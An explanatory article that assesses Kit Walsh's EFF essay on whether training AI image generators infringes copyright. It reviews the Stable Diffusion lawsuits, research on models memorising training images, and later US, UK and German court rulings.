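# Kit Walsh's essay "How We Think About Copyright and AI Art"

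## What does the essay argue, and what was it answering?

*How We Think About Copyright and AI Art* is an essay on US copyright law by Kit Walsh, an attorney at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that published it on 3 April 2023. It discusses AI image generators, programs that make pictures from text descriptions, and particularly Stable Diffusion, which the London company Stability AI released in August 2022. Companies train these programs on enormous numbers of pictures from the web, many of them under copyright. Walsh asks whether the copyright owners can forbid this and mostly concludes that they cannot. Walsh considers gathering the pictures "very likely" fair use and the trained model "probably not" an infringing work, and says the generated pictures rarely resemble those used in training.

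EFF's staff biography, *Kit Walsh*, lists a Harvard law degree, an MIT neuroscience degree and work at a private firm litigating patent, trademark and copyright cases. In August 2026, Walsh was still at EFF as Director of AI and Access-to-Knowledge Legal Projects. That October, EFF was still arguing against expanding copyright over AI training, in McSherry and Noble's (2026) *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*.

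The essay covers the legal questions. EFF's companion post, *AI Art Generators and the Online Image Market*, explains how the generators work, which jobs they might replace and who would gain if training required permission. Most of EFF's economic argument is in that post, and Walsh only refers to it.

### The two lawsuits

Walsh was writing about two lawsuits, both less than three months old, over Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. In training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to remove it. The model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture, guided by the user's text. Stability AI took the pictures and captions it trained the model on from LAION-5B, a German nonprofit's index of more than five billion web images. The index contains links to the images, so anyone training on it has to download them first.

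Three artists sued first, filing a proposed class action in federal court in San Francisco on 13 January 2023. Sarah Andersen draws the comic strip *Sarah's Scribbles*, Kelly McKernan paints in watercolour and gouache, and Karla Ortiz is an illustrator who also works for film and games. They sued Stability AI; Midjourney, which runs its own generator; and DeviantArt, an online art community that had built a paid app on Stable Diffusion. In Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), they alleged that Stability had copied billions of pictures without asking or paying. They also alleged that this harmed artists, because buyers who once had to commission a picture in an artist's style could now type the artist's name instead.

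The artists' boldest claim was that training leaves a compressed copy of every picture inside the model. They reasoned that a diffusion model works out, for each training picture, the series of steps that turns noise back into that picture, and then stores the steps. That would make the model a form of lossy compression, the technique behind MP3 and JPEG files, which throws away small details to save space. On the day of filing, Matthew Butterick, one of the artists' lawyers, publicly likened the whole process to storing an MP3 in *We've filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion* (2023). If he is right, the model itself is an infringing copy or a derivative work (a work based on an earlier one, such as a translation or an adaptation), whatever pictures it goes on to produce. Walsh spends more effort on this model-as-copy theory than on anything else. In August 2024 the court let the core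 copyright claims in an amended complaint go forward, according to the Joseph Saveri Law Firm.

The lawyers called Stable Diffusion a "21st-century collage tool". They argued that if the model has only copies to work with, each picture it makes is a blend of copies and therefore a derivative work. Walsh replies to the claim of "compressing" and never uses the word "collage".

The artists also admitted something awkward, that in general no output is likely to be a close match for any particular training picture. Elsewhere in the same document they said the products could reproduce any training picture at any time. The two statements can just about live together, since a thing may be possible and rare, but the first one handed the defendants an argument. Cleary Gottlieb's *Significant Roadblocks for Plaintiffs in Generative Artificial Intelligence Lawsuit*, a law-firm memo on a later ruling,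 treats it as an obstacle to proving infringement. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), objected that the artists had identified neither a particular work that Stability had copied nor a particular output that infringed. (Their footnotes did link to searches of the training data for each artist's name.)

Getty Images, the stock-photo agency, sued Stability AI in Delaware on 3 February after starting a case in Britain, as Bloomberg Government's *Getty Images Sues Stability AI Over Art Generator IP Violations* (2023) reported. Getty Images' *Complaint* (2023) alleged that Stability had followed the LAION links to Getty's websites and copied more than 12 million photographs with their captions. Getty based its claim on 7,216 of them, all with registered copyrights. It alleged that Stability made one copy when it downloaded a photograph, another when it encoded the photograph in a smaller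 form, and more when it added noise, and that it kept clean encoded versions to check the model's work against. Getty relied on those copies, and on the outputs, more than on any theory that the finished model is a collection of compressed photographs. It added that Stability had taken something already sold by Getty, which licensed images to technology companies for AI work.

Getty alleged that Stable Diffusion's outputs are sometimes "highly similar" to Getty's photographs. It cited research on memorisation, which occurs when a model retains a particular training item closely enough that someone can reproduce it. It also printed one of its photographs beside a Stable Diffusion picture with a distorted Getty watermark. Getty Images (2023) repeated all this in an amended complaint on 29 March, five days before Walsh's essay came out.

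Walsh oversimplifies the two suits by saying that the artists attack the system and Getty attacks the outputs. The artists also called every output a derivative work, and Getty also gave pages to the copying in training. Walsh writes that Getty offered no example of a similar output apart from the watermark, which understates the similarity in Getty's side-by-side pair, though that pair might not persuade a court.

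EFF's companion post has a good explanation for why Getty's watermark can appear in generated images. A program for spotting cancer can learn that a ruler in the picture means a tumour, because radiologists include a ruler to show a tumour's size. In the same way, a generator trained on many red-carpet photographs with Getty's watermark will add the mark as part of what such a photograph looks like. The watermark would then show that Getty's pictures were in the training set, but not that the generator had reproduced any one of them.

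In Smithsonian Magazine's *Are A.I. Image Generators Violating Copyright Laws?*, a Stability spokesperson responds to the artists that anyone who doubts this is fair use understands neither the technology nor the law. Walsh reaches much the same conclusion but hedges much more.

### What copyright covers

Copyright protects expression, not ideas or facts. Anyone may note that a painting shows a red barn at dusk, and anyone may paint another red barn at dusk, but the owner controls the particular way the first painter did it. The owner also controls derivative works, but only those that take enough protected expression from the original to meet the test for infringement, called substantial similarity. Copying that is too slight to count is called *de minimis* and does not infringe.

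Even if a plaintiff overcomes these obstacles, the defendant can still plead fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for the original. A use with a new purpose or character is "transformative", which counts in favour of fair use.

Downloading a picture makes an exact copy of all of it, so Walsh cannot argue that the copy lacks substantial similarity and has to rely on fair use. For the model, Walsh can argue both that it is not similar enough to the pictures to infringe and that, if it is, it is fair use.

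### The argument, step by step

Walsh starts with scraping, the automated downloading of pictures from the web, and is most confident here, judging it "very likely" to be fair use. One reason is that the copying is intermediate. A right to make some noninfringing use of a picture would have little value if the law forbade the steps that lead up to it, so courts often treat those steps as fair too. The copying is also analytical, since the copies exist so that software can study and index them, as with a search engine.

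This argument has two weaknesses. The point about intermediate copying relies on the argument's conclusion, since copying to make new pictures is lawful only if the new pictures are lawful, which the artists denied. Walsh also lists market harm, the fourth fair use factor, but never applies it here or later, which leaves the fair use defence incomplete. The omission matters because Walsh opens by granting that artists have reason to fear for their income, and both complaints were full of claims about lost sales, of the artists' commissions in one and Getty's licences in the other.

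Walsh then describes the model as a store of information about how arrangements of pixels go with the words in captions. Walsh says it is "just wrong" to call this compression, because a four-gigabyte file has no room for five billion pictures. That argument only rules out copies of *all* the training pictures, and Walsh puts off the question of whether the model holds a copy of *any* of them.

Even if the model is not a set of copies, it might still be an infringing derivative work of every picture in its training set. Walsh says "Probably not", for three reasons. First, a derivative work has to be substantially similar to the original to infringe, and a 10-line summary of a 15,000-line epic is not. Second, much of what the model stores belongs to nobody. That a cat has four legs and a tail is no one's creative choice, and even creative choices such as wavy lines for shaking or human expressions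 on animals are shared conventions. Third, whatever protected expression the model takes from each picture may be *de minimis*, or too little to infringe. This last reason depends on judging each picture separately. A model can take a great deal from five billion pictures together and almost nothing from any one of them, and an owner has to sue over particular pictures.

The epic is a well-chosen example because it shows that Walsh takes a model to be a description of works that doesn't contain the works themselves. It also shows how the comparison could fail. Nobody can rebuild the epic from ten lines, but if somebody could get a training picture back out of the model, the artists' comparison to a JPEG would be more accurate for that picture. Only an experiment, not legal argument, can settle whether this is possible.

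Walsh also argues that even if a court decided the model is a derivative work, creating it is "likely" fair use. The reasons are that fair use protects reverse engineering, search indexes and other analysis that produces new knowledge about works, and that people use the model to make new pictures. Walsh is slightly less confident here than about the scraping, where the wording was "very likely."

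Human artists learn styles from one another, in classes and on their own, and Walsh thinks it is no worse when a model does the same. According to Smithsonian Magazine, David Holz, Midjourney's chief executive, had drawn this comparison before either suit. The artists' lawyers had tried to preempt it by writing that "learning" is only a metaphor here. I think the comparison supports the essay's argument less than Walsh wants.

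The freedom to imitate a style applies to the finished work, and it does little to settle whether a company may download billions of pictures to train a model. Art students don't normally copy pictures on that scale to learn. Walsh is more convincing when she argues that a model learns what "in the style of" an artist means partly from other people's pictures tagged that way, so much of the information comes from human imitators who were within their rights.

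On the remaining issue, the outputs, Walsh observes that neither complaint includes an example of a substantially similar picture. Privacy research suggests such pictures are rare, fewer than one in a million even with prompts designed to produce them. Walsh admits that a researcher's measure of resemblance is not the legal test but treats the figures as informative. On this reading, at most a handful of copyright owners might have a claim, and neither set of plaintiffs had suggested it was among them.

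Walsh's most important concession is that the strongest copyright suit against a diffusion model would likely come from the owner of a picture the model had reproduced. Walsh thus allows that these companies could infringe, but argues that these plaintiffs had brought a weaker case than somebody else might.

A user can also cause the copying by prompting the program repeatedly until it produces someone else's work. Walsh writes that the user is then liable and the tool's maker or provider is not. Walsh should have qualified this claim with "likely", because US law also has secondary liability, which is responsibility for infringement that someone else commits. The artists had pleaded a form of it. In their second count, they sought to make the companies liable for any infringement by "Imposters", people who put an artist's name in a prompt and passed off the result as that artist's work.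 Walsh does not discuss that count.

The essay closes by warning that the artists' theory, if a court accepted it, would endanger artists who borrow from one another. Walsh refers readers to the companion post for the question of who would profit if training on copyrighted work required permission. In that post, EFF assumes for the sake of argument that permission is required and asks what large companies would do next. The post's economic argument therefore does not depend on Walsh being right about the law.

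## Do image generators keep copies of their training pictures?

Walsh responds to the theory that the model is a copy of its training pictures by arguing that a four-gigabyte file has no room for five billion pictures. To judge this argument, we need to know what the file contains and which pictures the developers actually used.

### How a diffusion model learns

CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* describes the model's training, which repeats the same steps many times. First, a program called an autoencoder shrinks a picture. A 512-by-512-pixel picture with three colour values per pixel takes 786,432 numbers, and the shrunken version takes 16,384. Another program, the text encoder, turns the picture's caption into numbers. The software then mixes random noise into the shrunken picture and passes it, with the encoded caption, to the main network, which predicts the noise. Finally,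 the software compares the prediction with the real noise and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, write the aim as making this quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the training pictures:

‖ε − f(√a·x + √(1−a)·ε, t)‖²

Here x is the picture, ε is the noise and f is the network. As the step t goes up, the number a falls from 1 (a clean picture) to 0 (only noise). The expression measures how far the network's guess is from the true noise.

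After training, the model file holds only weights, about 890 million for the main network and more for the autoencoder and text encoder. The file could still count as a copy of a training picture, even though nobody could open it and find one. People call an MP3 a copy of a song because a player can rebuild the song from it, although the MP3 doesn't store the sound wave itself.

In theory, a network that did this exercise perfectly would produce only copies of its training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain why in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. The best way to remove noise from a picture is to calculate how likely each training picture is to be the original, and to move towards each in proportion to that probability. Moving towards one picture makes it more likely to be the original, so the next step gives it more weight, until the process ends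 on an exact copy.

The artists' complaint alleged that the model works out and stores how to get back to every training picture. That is close to a description of a perfect diffusion model. Real models produce new pictures because they are imperfect. This is partly because, as Walsh points out, the model file is too small to hold copies of all the training pictures.

### Four gigabytes and five billion pictures

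Four gigabytes divided by five billion pictures is 0.8 bytes each, or about six bits. But Stable Diffusion's developers didn't train it on all five billion pictures in the LAION-5B index. According to the model card, they started with the roughly two billion pictures with English captions, then moved on to smaller subsets, first of high-resolution pictures and later of good-looking ones. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) puts the last subset at 600 million.

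The card also lists the number of training steps and the number of pictures in each. Version 1.4, which both research teams tested, was trained for 1,171,000 steps of 2,048 pictures, or about 2.4 billion pictures counting repeats. It therefore can't have been trained on five billion different pictures. The first stage used at most 485 million, about a quarter of the English set.

| Pictures counted | Number | Bytes per picture in a 4 GB file |
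|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B index, as in the essay | 5 billion | 0.8 |
| All viewings in training, version 1.4 | 2.4 billion | 1.7 |
| English-caption set | 2 billion | 2 |
| Last subset of good-looking pictures | 600 million | 6.7 |
| High-resolution subset | 170 million | 24 |

Walsh's conclusion survives the correction. Even a tiny image file takes thousands of bytes, so 24 bytes is hopeless. A model ten times larger, trained on the same 2.4 billion viewings, would still have only 17 bytes for each. (File size is a loose measure of what a model holds in any case. The developers suggest that users who are short of memory load the same weights at half the precision, which halves the bytes per picture.)

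An average doesn't show how evenly the model spreads its capacity across pictures, though. The model could store a hundred pictures at 50 kilobytes each in five megabytes, about 0.1 per cent of the file, without changing the average. Training rewards good guesses, not an even spread, and a picture that comes up hundreds of times gives the network hundreds of chances to improve its guesses about that picture. Walsh allows for this by writing that there is no way to recreate the training pictures "with few exceptions", so the argument depends on how few exceptions there are.

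### Getting pictures back out

Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google and its sister company DeepMind, tested whether image generators keep copies of their training pictures. They treated Stable Diffusion's training set as 160 million pictures and selected the 350,000 with the most near-duplicates, because earlier work had found that models are much more likely to memorise duplicated items. They used the captions of those pictures as prompts and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all.

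To find copies, the researchers generated 500 pictures from each prompt, each starting from different noise. If the model were producing new pictures, all 500 should differ, so the researchers flagged a prompt when at least ten were nearly identical. They compared the pictures tile by tile, because otherwise pictures with the same grey background looked alike. Then they compared the flagged pictures with the training set and counted a match when the difference was at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ninety-four pictures matched. Looking through the top thousand by eye, the researchers found 13 more near-copies, which makes 107, though they report 109.

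Walsh put the chance of a copy at "literally less than one in a million". The researchers found 94 copies in 175 million generated pictures, or about 1 in 1.9 million, which supports that figure. But they tried to reproduce only 350,000 training pictures, and measured against those, the rate is about 1 in 3,700, well above Walsh's figure.

The division that supports Walsh also mixes training pictures with generated ones. The 94 are different training pictures, and each had to appear at least ten times among the 175 million generated pictures to be detected. At least 940 of the generated pictures were therefore copies, or about 1 in 186,000.

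Neither rate is the risk for any one heavily duplicated picture. If the model has memorised the picture, typing its caption produces a copy at least 1 time in 50. For most other pictures, the risk may be close to zero. "Less than one in a million" is an average over hundreds of thousands of prompts, nearly all of which failed, but Walsh presents it as the odds for a prompt "specifically designed" to produce a copy.

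Walsh's "handful" of copyright owners also looks low. About 35 per cent of the recovered pictures carried a notice restricting their use, and another 61 per cent had no notice, which doesn't make them free to use. But the researchers had picked the pictures the generator was most likely to reproduce and still found only about a hundred. Their test was also strict, excluding a recognisable new portrait of Barack Obama because it matched no particular photograph.

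The same team also tested Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released, and recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures. They call this a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, though the comparison is a little unfair, since the top 1,000 are easier targets than the top 350,000 tested on Stable Diffusion. They then picked 500 pictures that were unlike the rest of Imagen's training set and recovered three, although each had appeared only once. The same method recovered none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. Walsh says copying can happen only if a picture is duplicated many times, which fits the Stable Diffusion results but is wrong about Imagen.

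The essay also says that removing duplicates can substantially reduce the risk. CompVis took no extra steps to remove them and acknowledges "some degree of memorization" in the model card. When Nasr and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the training set of a small test model, the number of pictures they could recover fell from 1,280 to 986. They expected this to help more in large models, where copying was more closely tied to duplication.

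Six weeks after the essay came out, *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) described a kind of copy that survives the clean-up. Webster calls it a template copy. The model reproduces most of a training picture but varies part of it, so a simple comparison misses the match. He extracted training pictures from several newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney version 4.

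### Copying part of a picture

A generator can also copy a sofa or a background and invent the rest. Somepalli and colleagues looked for this kind of copying. They counted an object as copied if it appeared identically in a generated picture and a training picture, apart from small changes such as flipping or cropping. They took 9,000 random captions from the training data, generated pictures from them, and used copy-detection software to find the closest match for each. About 170 pictures, or 1.88 per cent, scored above 0.5 for similarity, the level above which the researchers saw a significant amount of copying. Adding the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced the same sofa about a fifth of the time.

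That is roughly one picture in 53, without anyone trying to extract anything. The figure could be too low, because the team was able to search only 12 million training pictures, less than 0.6 per cent of the total. It could also be too high for ordinary use, since captions from the training data contain phrases that may lead the model to reproduce particular pictures. And a high score on copy-detection software doesn't establish substantial similarity. Still, Walsh says the model generates pictures resembling "elements of the training data" only "in rare circumstances", but 2 per cent is not very rare for a tool that people use millions of times.

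Somepalli and colleagues also trained small models on photographs of faces. Models trained on 300 or 3,000 pictures copied them blatantly. With the full set of 30,000, the output resembled training pictures but wasn't identical to them. So Walsh is right that copying becomes harder as the number of pictures grows relative to the model.

Duplication doesn't explain all the copying, because the small sets probably contained few duplicates. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) attributes copying to large models tying particular captions too closely to particular pictures, and treats copying as a matter of degree. According to *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026), partial copying is harder to detect than copying of whole pictures, so a count like 94 probably misses a good deal of it.

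Most extraction methods also need information from outside the model. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier attacks relied on things like known captions or access to the training set. An ordinary user has neither, which makes accidental copying of a whole picture less likely. But an artist who suspects copying by a company with a secret training set also lacks them, so the copying will be hard to prove.

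All this bears on the lawyers' phrase "21st-century collage tool". Kamb and Ganguli studied small models with two limits. The network generated each part of the picture using only its immediate surroundings, and it applied the same rule everywhere, with no information about position. They proved that the best possible model under those limits builds a mosaic of patches from different training pictures. If the training set is one all-black picture and one all-white picture, a perfect model can produce only those two, but a model with these limits can produce a huge number of black-and-white patterns.

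They then gave their formula and some real trained models the same starting noise. The formula predicted the models' pictures with a median score of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. It even predicted trousers with three legs, which appear because distant parts of the picture are generated without regard to each other.

"Collage" is therefore a fair word for these small models, but it doesn't help the artists much. By the end of the process each patch is less than about five pixels across, and it's hard to see how anyone could own that. Stable Diffusion also has attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence one another. On a small model with attention the score fell to 0.77, though a theory of pure copying scored only 0.48. The recycled sofa is better evidence of collage in Stable Diffusion itself, but it supports the lawyers' description for only some of the pictures,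 and they had applied it to all of them.

### Two courts, two answers

Nasr and colleagues note that lawyers and engineers disagree over whether a network that can reproduce a picture "contains" it. In November 2025 two European courts ruled on the question a week apart and reached opposite conclusions.

The first was the English High Court, in Getty's British case against Stability AI. By the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. It was left with a claim of secondary infringement, which in English law means dealing in infringing copies and differs from secondary liability in the US. Getty had to show that Stability had imported or distributed an "article" that it knew, or had reason to believe, was an "infringing copy" (Popple and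 Acton, 2026).

Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because Stability would have infringed copyright by making it in Britain. On this view, the model needn't contain a copy of anything. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, reports that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so a downloadable file could qualify. But she held that a model can't be an infringing copy if it "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" (quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*) and has never done so.

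That is close to Walsh's position but weak evidence for it. Because the output claim was gone, the court didn't have to decide whether Stable Diffusion had infringed by reproducing any of Getty's photographs. If the judge meant every picture in the training set, not just Getty's, her sentence conflicts with the developers' model card.

Getty won a limited trade mark claim over its watermark. According to Mondaq, the judge held Stability responsible for the watermarked pictures, not the user who typed the prompt. The ruling concerned trade mark law, but it's the reverse of what Walsh says about users and copyright.

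In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Tobitt (2025) quotes her as saying the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The other ruling came from the Munich Regional Court and concerned song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over nine songs whose words ChatGPT could recite. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* sets out the reasoning. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. ChatGPT reproduced them in response to prompts as simple as a request for a song's refrain. The court concluded that the lyrics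 were fixed in the model's weights, which is enough for a reproduction under EU law, and that GEMA didn't have to identify the specific weights that held them. It found that both the memorisation and the chatbot's answers infringed copyright. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the court also refused to apply Germany's exception for text and data mining.

The evidence accounts for much of the difference between the rulings. GEMA could show the court nine works coming out of the model, while Getty had given up its claim about outputs. The courts also applied different laws, one about reproduction and the other about dealing in infringing copies. One can accept both rulings by holding that a model contains only the works someone can get out of it. On that view, Stable Diffusion would contain the 94 recovered pictures and almost none of its other training pictures. The artists' theory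 would fail as a claim about every training picture, but Walsh's calculation, which divides four gigabytes by five billion pictures, would not rebut a claim by the owner of one of the 94.

On 31 July 2026, the Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose program generates music, Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema*. According to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a report in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, the court again found copies in the model and, like the artists' lawyers, compared the model to a JPEG or an MP3. The court went further than in its earlier ruling by also considering Suno's training in the United States. After examining American fair use at length, it found that the training infringed too, partly because Suno had got round YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs.

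The OpenAI ruling isn't final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court. The EU's highest court may also affect the outcome. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 one of the court's advisers suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright.

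## How have US courts ruled since?

William Orrick, the federal judge hearing the artists' case in San Francisco, has ruled twice on which of their claims can go ahead. He has not yet decided whether training Stable Diffusion was fair use. Other judges have decided whether training AI on books and on legal summaries was fair use, and their reasoning gives some idea of how Walsh's argument would do in court.

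### The artists' case

In October 2023, Orrick dismissed almost all the claims. Ortiz and McKernan permanently lost their copyright claims because neither had registered a copyright. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that represents Midjourney, explains that US law requires registration before a lawsuit. Andersen could continue only with claims over the pictures she had registered.

Orrick also rejected the argument that every picture the generators produce is a derivative work. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Roadblocks for Plaintiffs in Generative Artificial Intelligence Lawsuit* (2023), he held that an output is a derivative work only if it is substantially similar to a copyrighted picture. Walsh had argued the same thing six months earlier.

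The judge was also unconvinced by the model-as-copy theory, but he didn't rule it out. Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* explains that he found the complaint unclear about whether Stable Diffusion contained actual copies. He told the artists to define "compressed copies" and support the idea with facts. The only claim to survive was that Stability had copied pictures to train the model, the copying Walsh was most confident in calling fair use.

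The artists then filed a new complaint that added seven plaintiffs, another defendant (Runway AI, which they said had helped to train Stable Diffusion) and a claim that Stability and Runway had induced other people to infringe. As further evidence, they cited research on memorisation, including the study in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred training pictures from Stable Diffusion. They also attached pictures that the generators had made when someone typed in the artists' names, and quoted Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, boasting that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them.

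That quotation is embarrassing for anyone who agrees with Walsh that it is "just wrong" to call the model compression, but it can't be literally true. It implies shrinking pictures by a factor of 50,000, while an ordinary JPEG manages perhaps ten or twenty. It is therefore better evidence of how Stability promoted its product than of how the product works.

In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, decided on 12 August 2024, Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let all the contested copyright claims proceed. He considered two versions of the model-as-copy theory. One holds that the trained model is an infringing copy or derivative work, and the other that distributing the model amounts to distributing the artists' pictures. He wrote that both depend on whether the pictures are in the model "in some manner". The claims could proceed at this stage even though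 the model might store the pictures only as mathematics, because a film stored on videotape is still a film.

This weakens one part of Walsh's argument. Walsh says the model is "probably not" an infringing derivative work, first because it isn't substantially similar to any picture. The defendants cited cases requiring that similarity, but Orrick called those cases "unhelpful" where the artists allege that the product uses their works whenever it runs. He added that similarity might still be a hurdle, depending on the evidence about how the models work. He also said he didn't strictly need to address the theory, because Runway hadn't challenged the claim about copying for training.

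DeviantArt argued, much as Walsh does, that it was implausible that the model could reproduce these artists' work, because the researchers had tried 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures and found only 109 near-copies. Orrick refused to decide the point on the written filings alone, since the artists dispute what can be inferred from those numbers.

That refusal follows from the fact that Orrick was ruling on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they could then plausibly win. The artists therefore only had to allege that their pictures remain in the model. To win, they will have to prove it and overcome the fair use defence, which Orrick expressly left for later.

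The artists also lost several claims in August 2024. Orrick permanently dismissed the claim that the companies had illegally stripped signatures and other copyright information from the pictures, because nobody alleged that Stable Diffusion had produced an identical copy of a plaintiff's work. He acknowledged that courts disagree over whether the copy has to be identical. Walsh had noted the lack of a matching output 16 months earlier. By August 2024, the artists had pictures resembling their work but still no exact copy.

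Orrick allowed five of the artists to pursue a claim that Walsh doesn't consider. Midjourney's chief executive had promoted a list of about 4,700 artists whose styles the product could imitate. The five argue under trade mark law that this suggested they endorsed Midjourney, and that each artist's work has a distinctive look which the law should protect as it does a product's packaging. Orrick acknowledged that courts have almost always refused to protect an artist's style this way, but he wanted fuller evidence before deciding. If the claim succeeds, artists could gain some control over imitations of their style, even though Walsh is right that copyright gives them none.

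A decision is a long way off. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 Judge Orrick set the hearing for 29 September 2027. At the hearing, he will consider whether the artists can sue on behalf of everyone in their position, and whether the evidence is one-sided enough to decide any issues without a trial. There is no trial date, and the first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, nearly four years after the artists sued.

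Getty's American case is at an even earlier stage. In August 2025 Getty dropped its Delaware suit and refiled in San Francisco, where Judge Trina Thompson let most of the case proceed on 23 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). The surviving claims cover the alleged copying of more than 12 million photographs and the watermark. Getty dropped its training claim in Britain, so it may get a ruling on the copying itself in California.

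### Is training fair use?

Two days apart in June 2025, two judges in the same San Francisco court ruled that training AI on books was fair use in the cases before them. They disagreed about why, and their disagreement matters more for artists than the results do.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued over the training of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Judge William Alsup held that training a model to write new text was highly transformative and therefore fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites to keep as a permanent library, and he held that this wasn't fair use. The parties settled before an appeals court could review the decision.

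*Bartz* is the best support Walsh has had from an American court. Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the model had kept compressed copies of the books, and still found the training fair. Walsh similarly argues that creating the model is "likely" fair use even if it is a derivative work. However, the writers, unlike the artists, hadn't alleged infringing outputs. Alsup indicated that the case would have been different if they had alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies.

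His ruling on piracy is less relevant to Stable Diffusion, whose developers collected pictures from the open web. Walsh assumes that anyone could view those pictures, which is mostly true. But people often repost artists' work without permission, and a court might have to decide whether downloading an unauthorised repost is more like scanning a purchased book or downloading a pirated one.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen writers sued over Llama, Meta's language model. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that the training was transformative, but he put much more weight on market harm. A model that can turn out endless books might leave human writers with few buyers even if it never copies a sentence. Chhabria thought this harm, known as market dilution, would often defeat a fair use defence. He ruled for Meta because these writers had barely made the argument and offered no real evidence for it. He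 stressed that he was not declaring Meta's conduct lawful in general.

*Kadrey* exposes the largest gap in the essay, the missing discussion of market harm, and undermines the comparison with human learners. Alsup had used a version of that comparison, likening the writers' complaint about competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce too many competing books. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works.

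Illustrators may find it easier than novelists to prove dilution. A company that needs a picture for a brochure will often accept a substitute, but a reader who wants a particular author's next novel usually won't. The artists have alleged lost commissions from the start, but they would still have trouble showing that the companies' use of *their* pictures caused the loss, because a generator trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright pictures could also flood the market.

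Chhabria and Alsup agreed, in Walsh's favor, not to count the fee that an AI company might have paid to train on a work as harm to the owner. Any fair use deprives the owner of a possible fee, so counting it would assume that the owner had a right to charge. This is bad for Getty, which already sells pictures for AI training.

A third judge had taken the opposite view of such fees a few months earlier, in a case about Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built a search engine for lawyers. Editors at its big rival, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw, write short summaries of points of law called headnotes. A contractor working for Ross used thousands of these headnotes to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions graded by how well they answered it. Ross trained its search engine on the memos. Users who typed in a question saw passages from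 the opinions, which are free of copyright, but no headnotes.

In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross's copying of 2,243 of the headnotes wasn't fair use. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* describes how he relied on *Warhol*, a Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince. That decision held that new expression doesn't make a use transformative if it serves much the same purpose as the original. Bibas found that Ross's use had no new purpose because Ross used the headnotes to build a legal research tool that competed with Westlaw. *Warhol* came out in May 2023, six weeks after Walsh's essay, and makes the essay's case for transformative use harder to win.

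Bibas also found harm to a possible market for AI training data. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), he thought it didn't matter whether Thomson Reuters had ever used that data to train its own tools. If other courts follow him, Getty's position becomes much stronger, because the market for its pictures as training data already exists.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling. It was the first decision by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that Ross had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross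 had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it.

The ruling is a problem for Walsh's argument that intermediate copying is often fair if the end result doesn't infringe. EFF had filed a brief in the appeal. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists, among the questions on appeal, whether fair use protects internal copying for a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs". On the facts of this case, the answer was no. Walsh's argument may still hold in many cases, but non-infringing outputs evidently don't guarantee that the copying is fair use.

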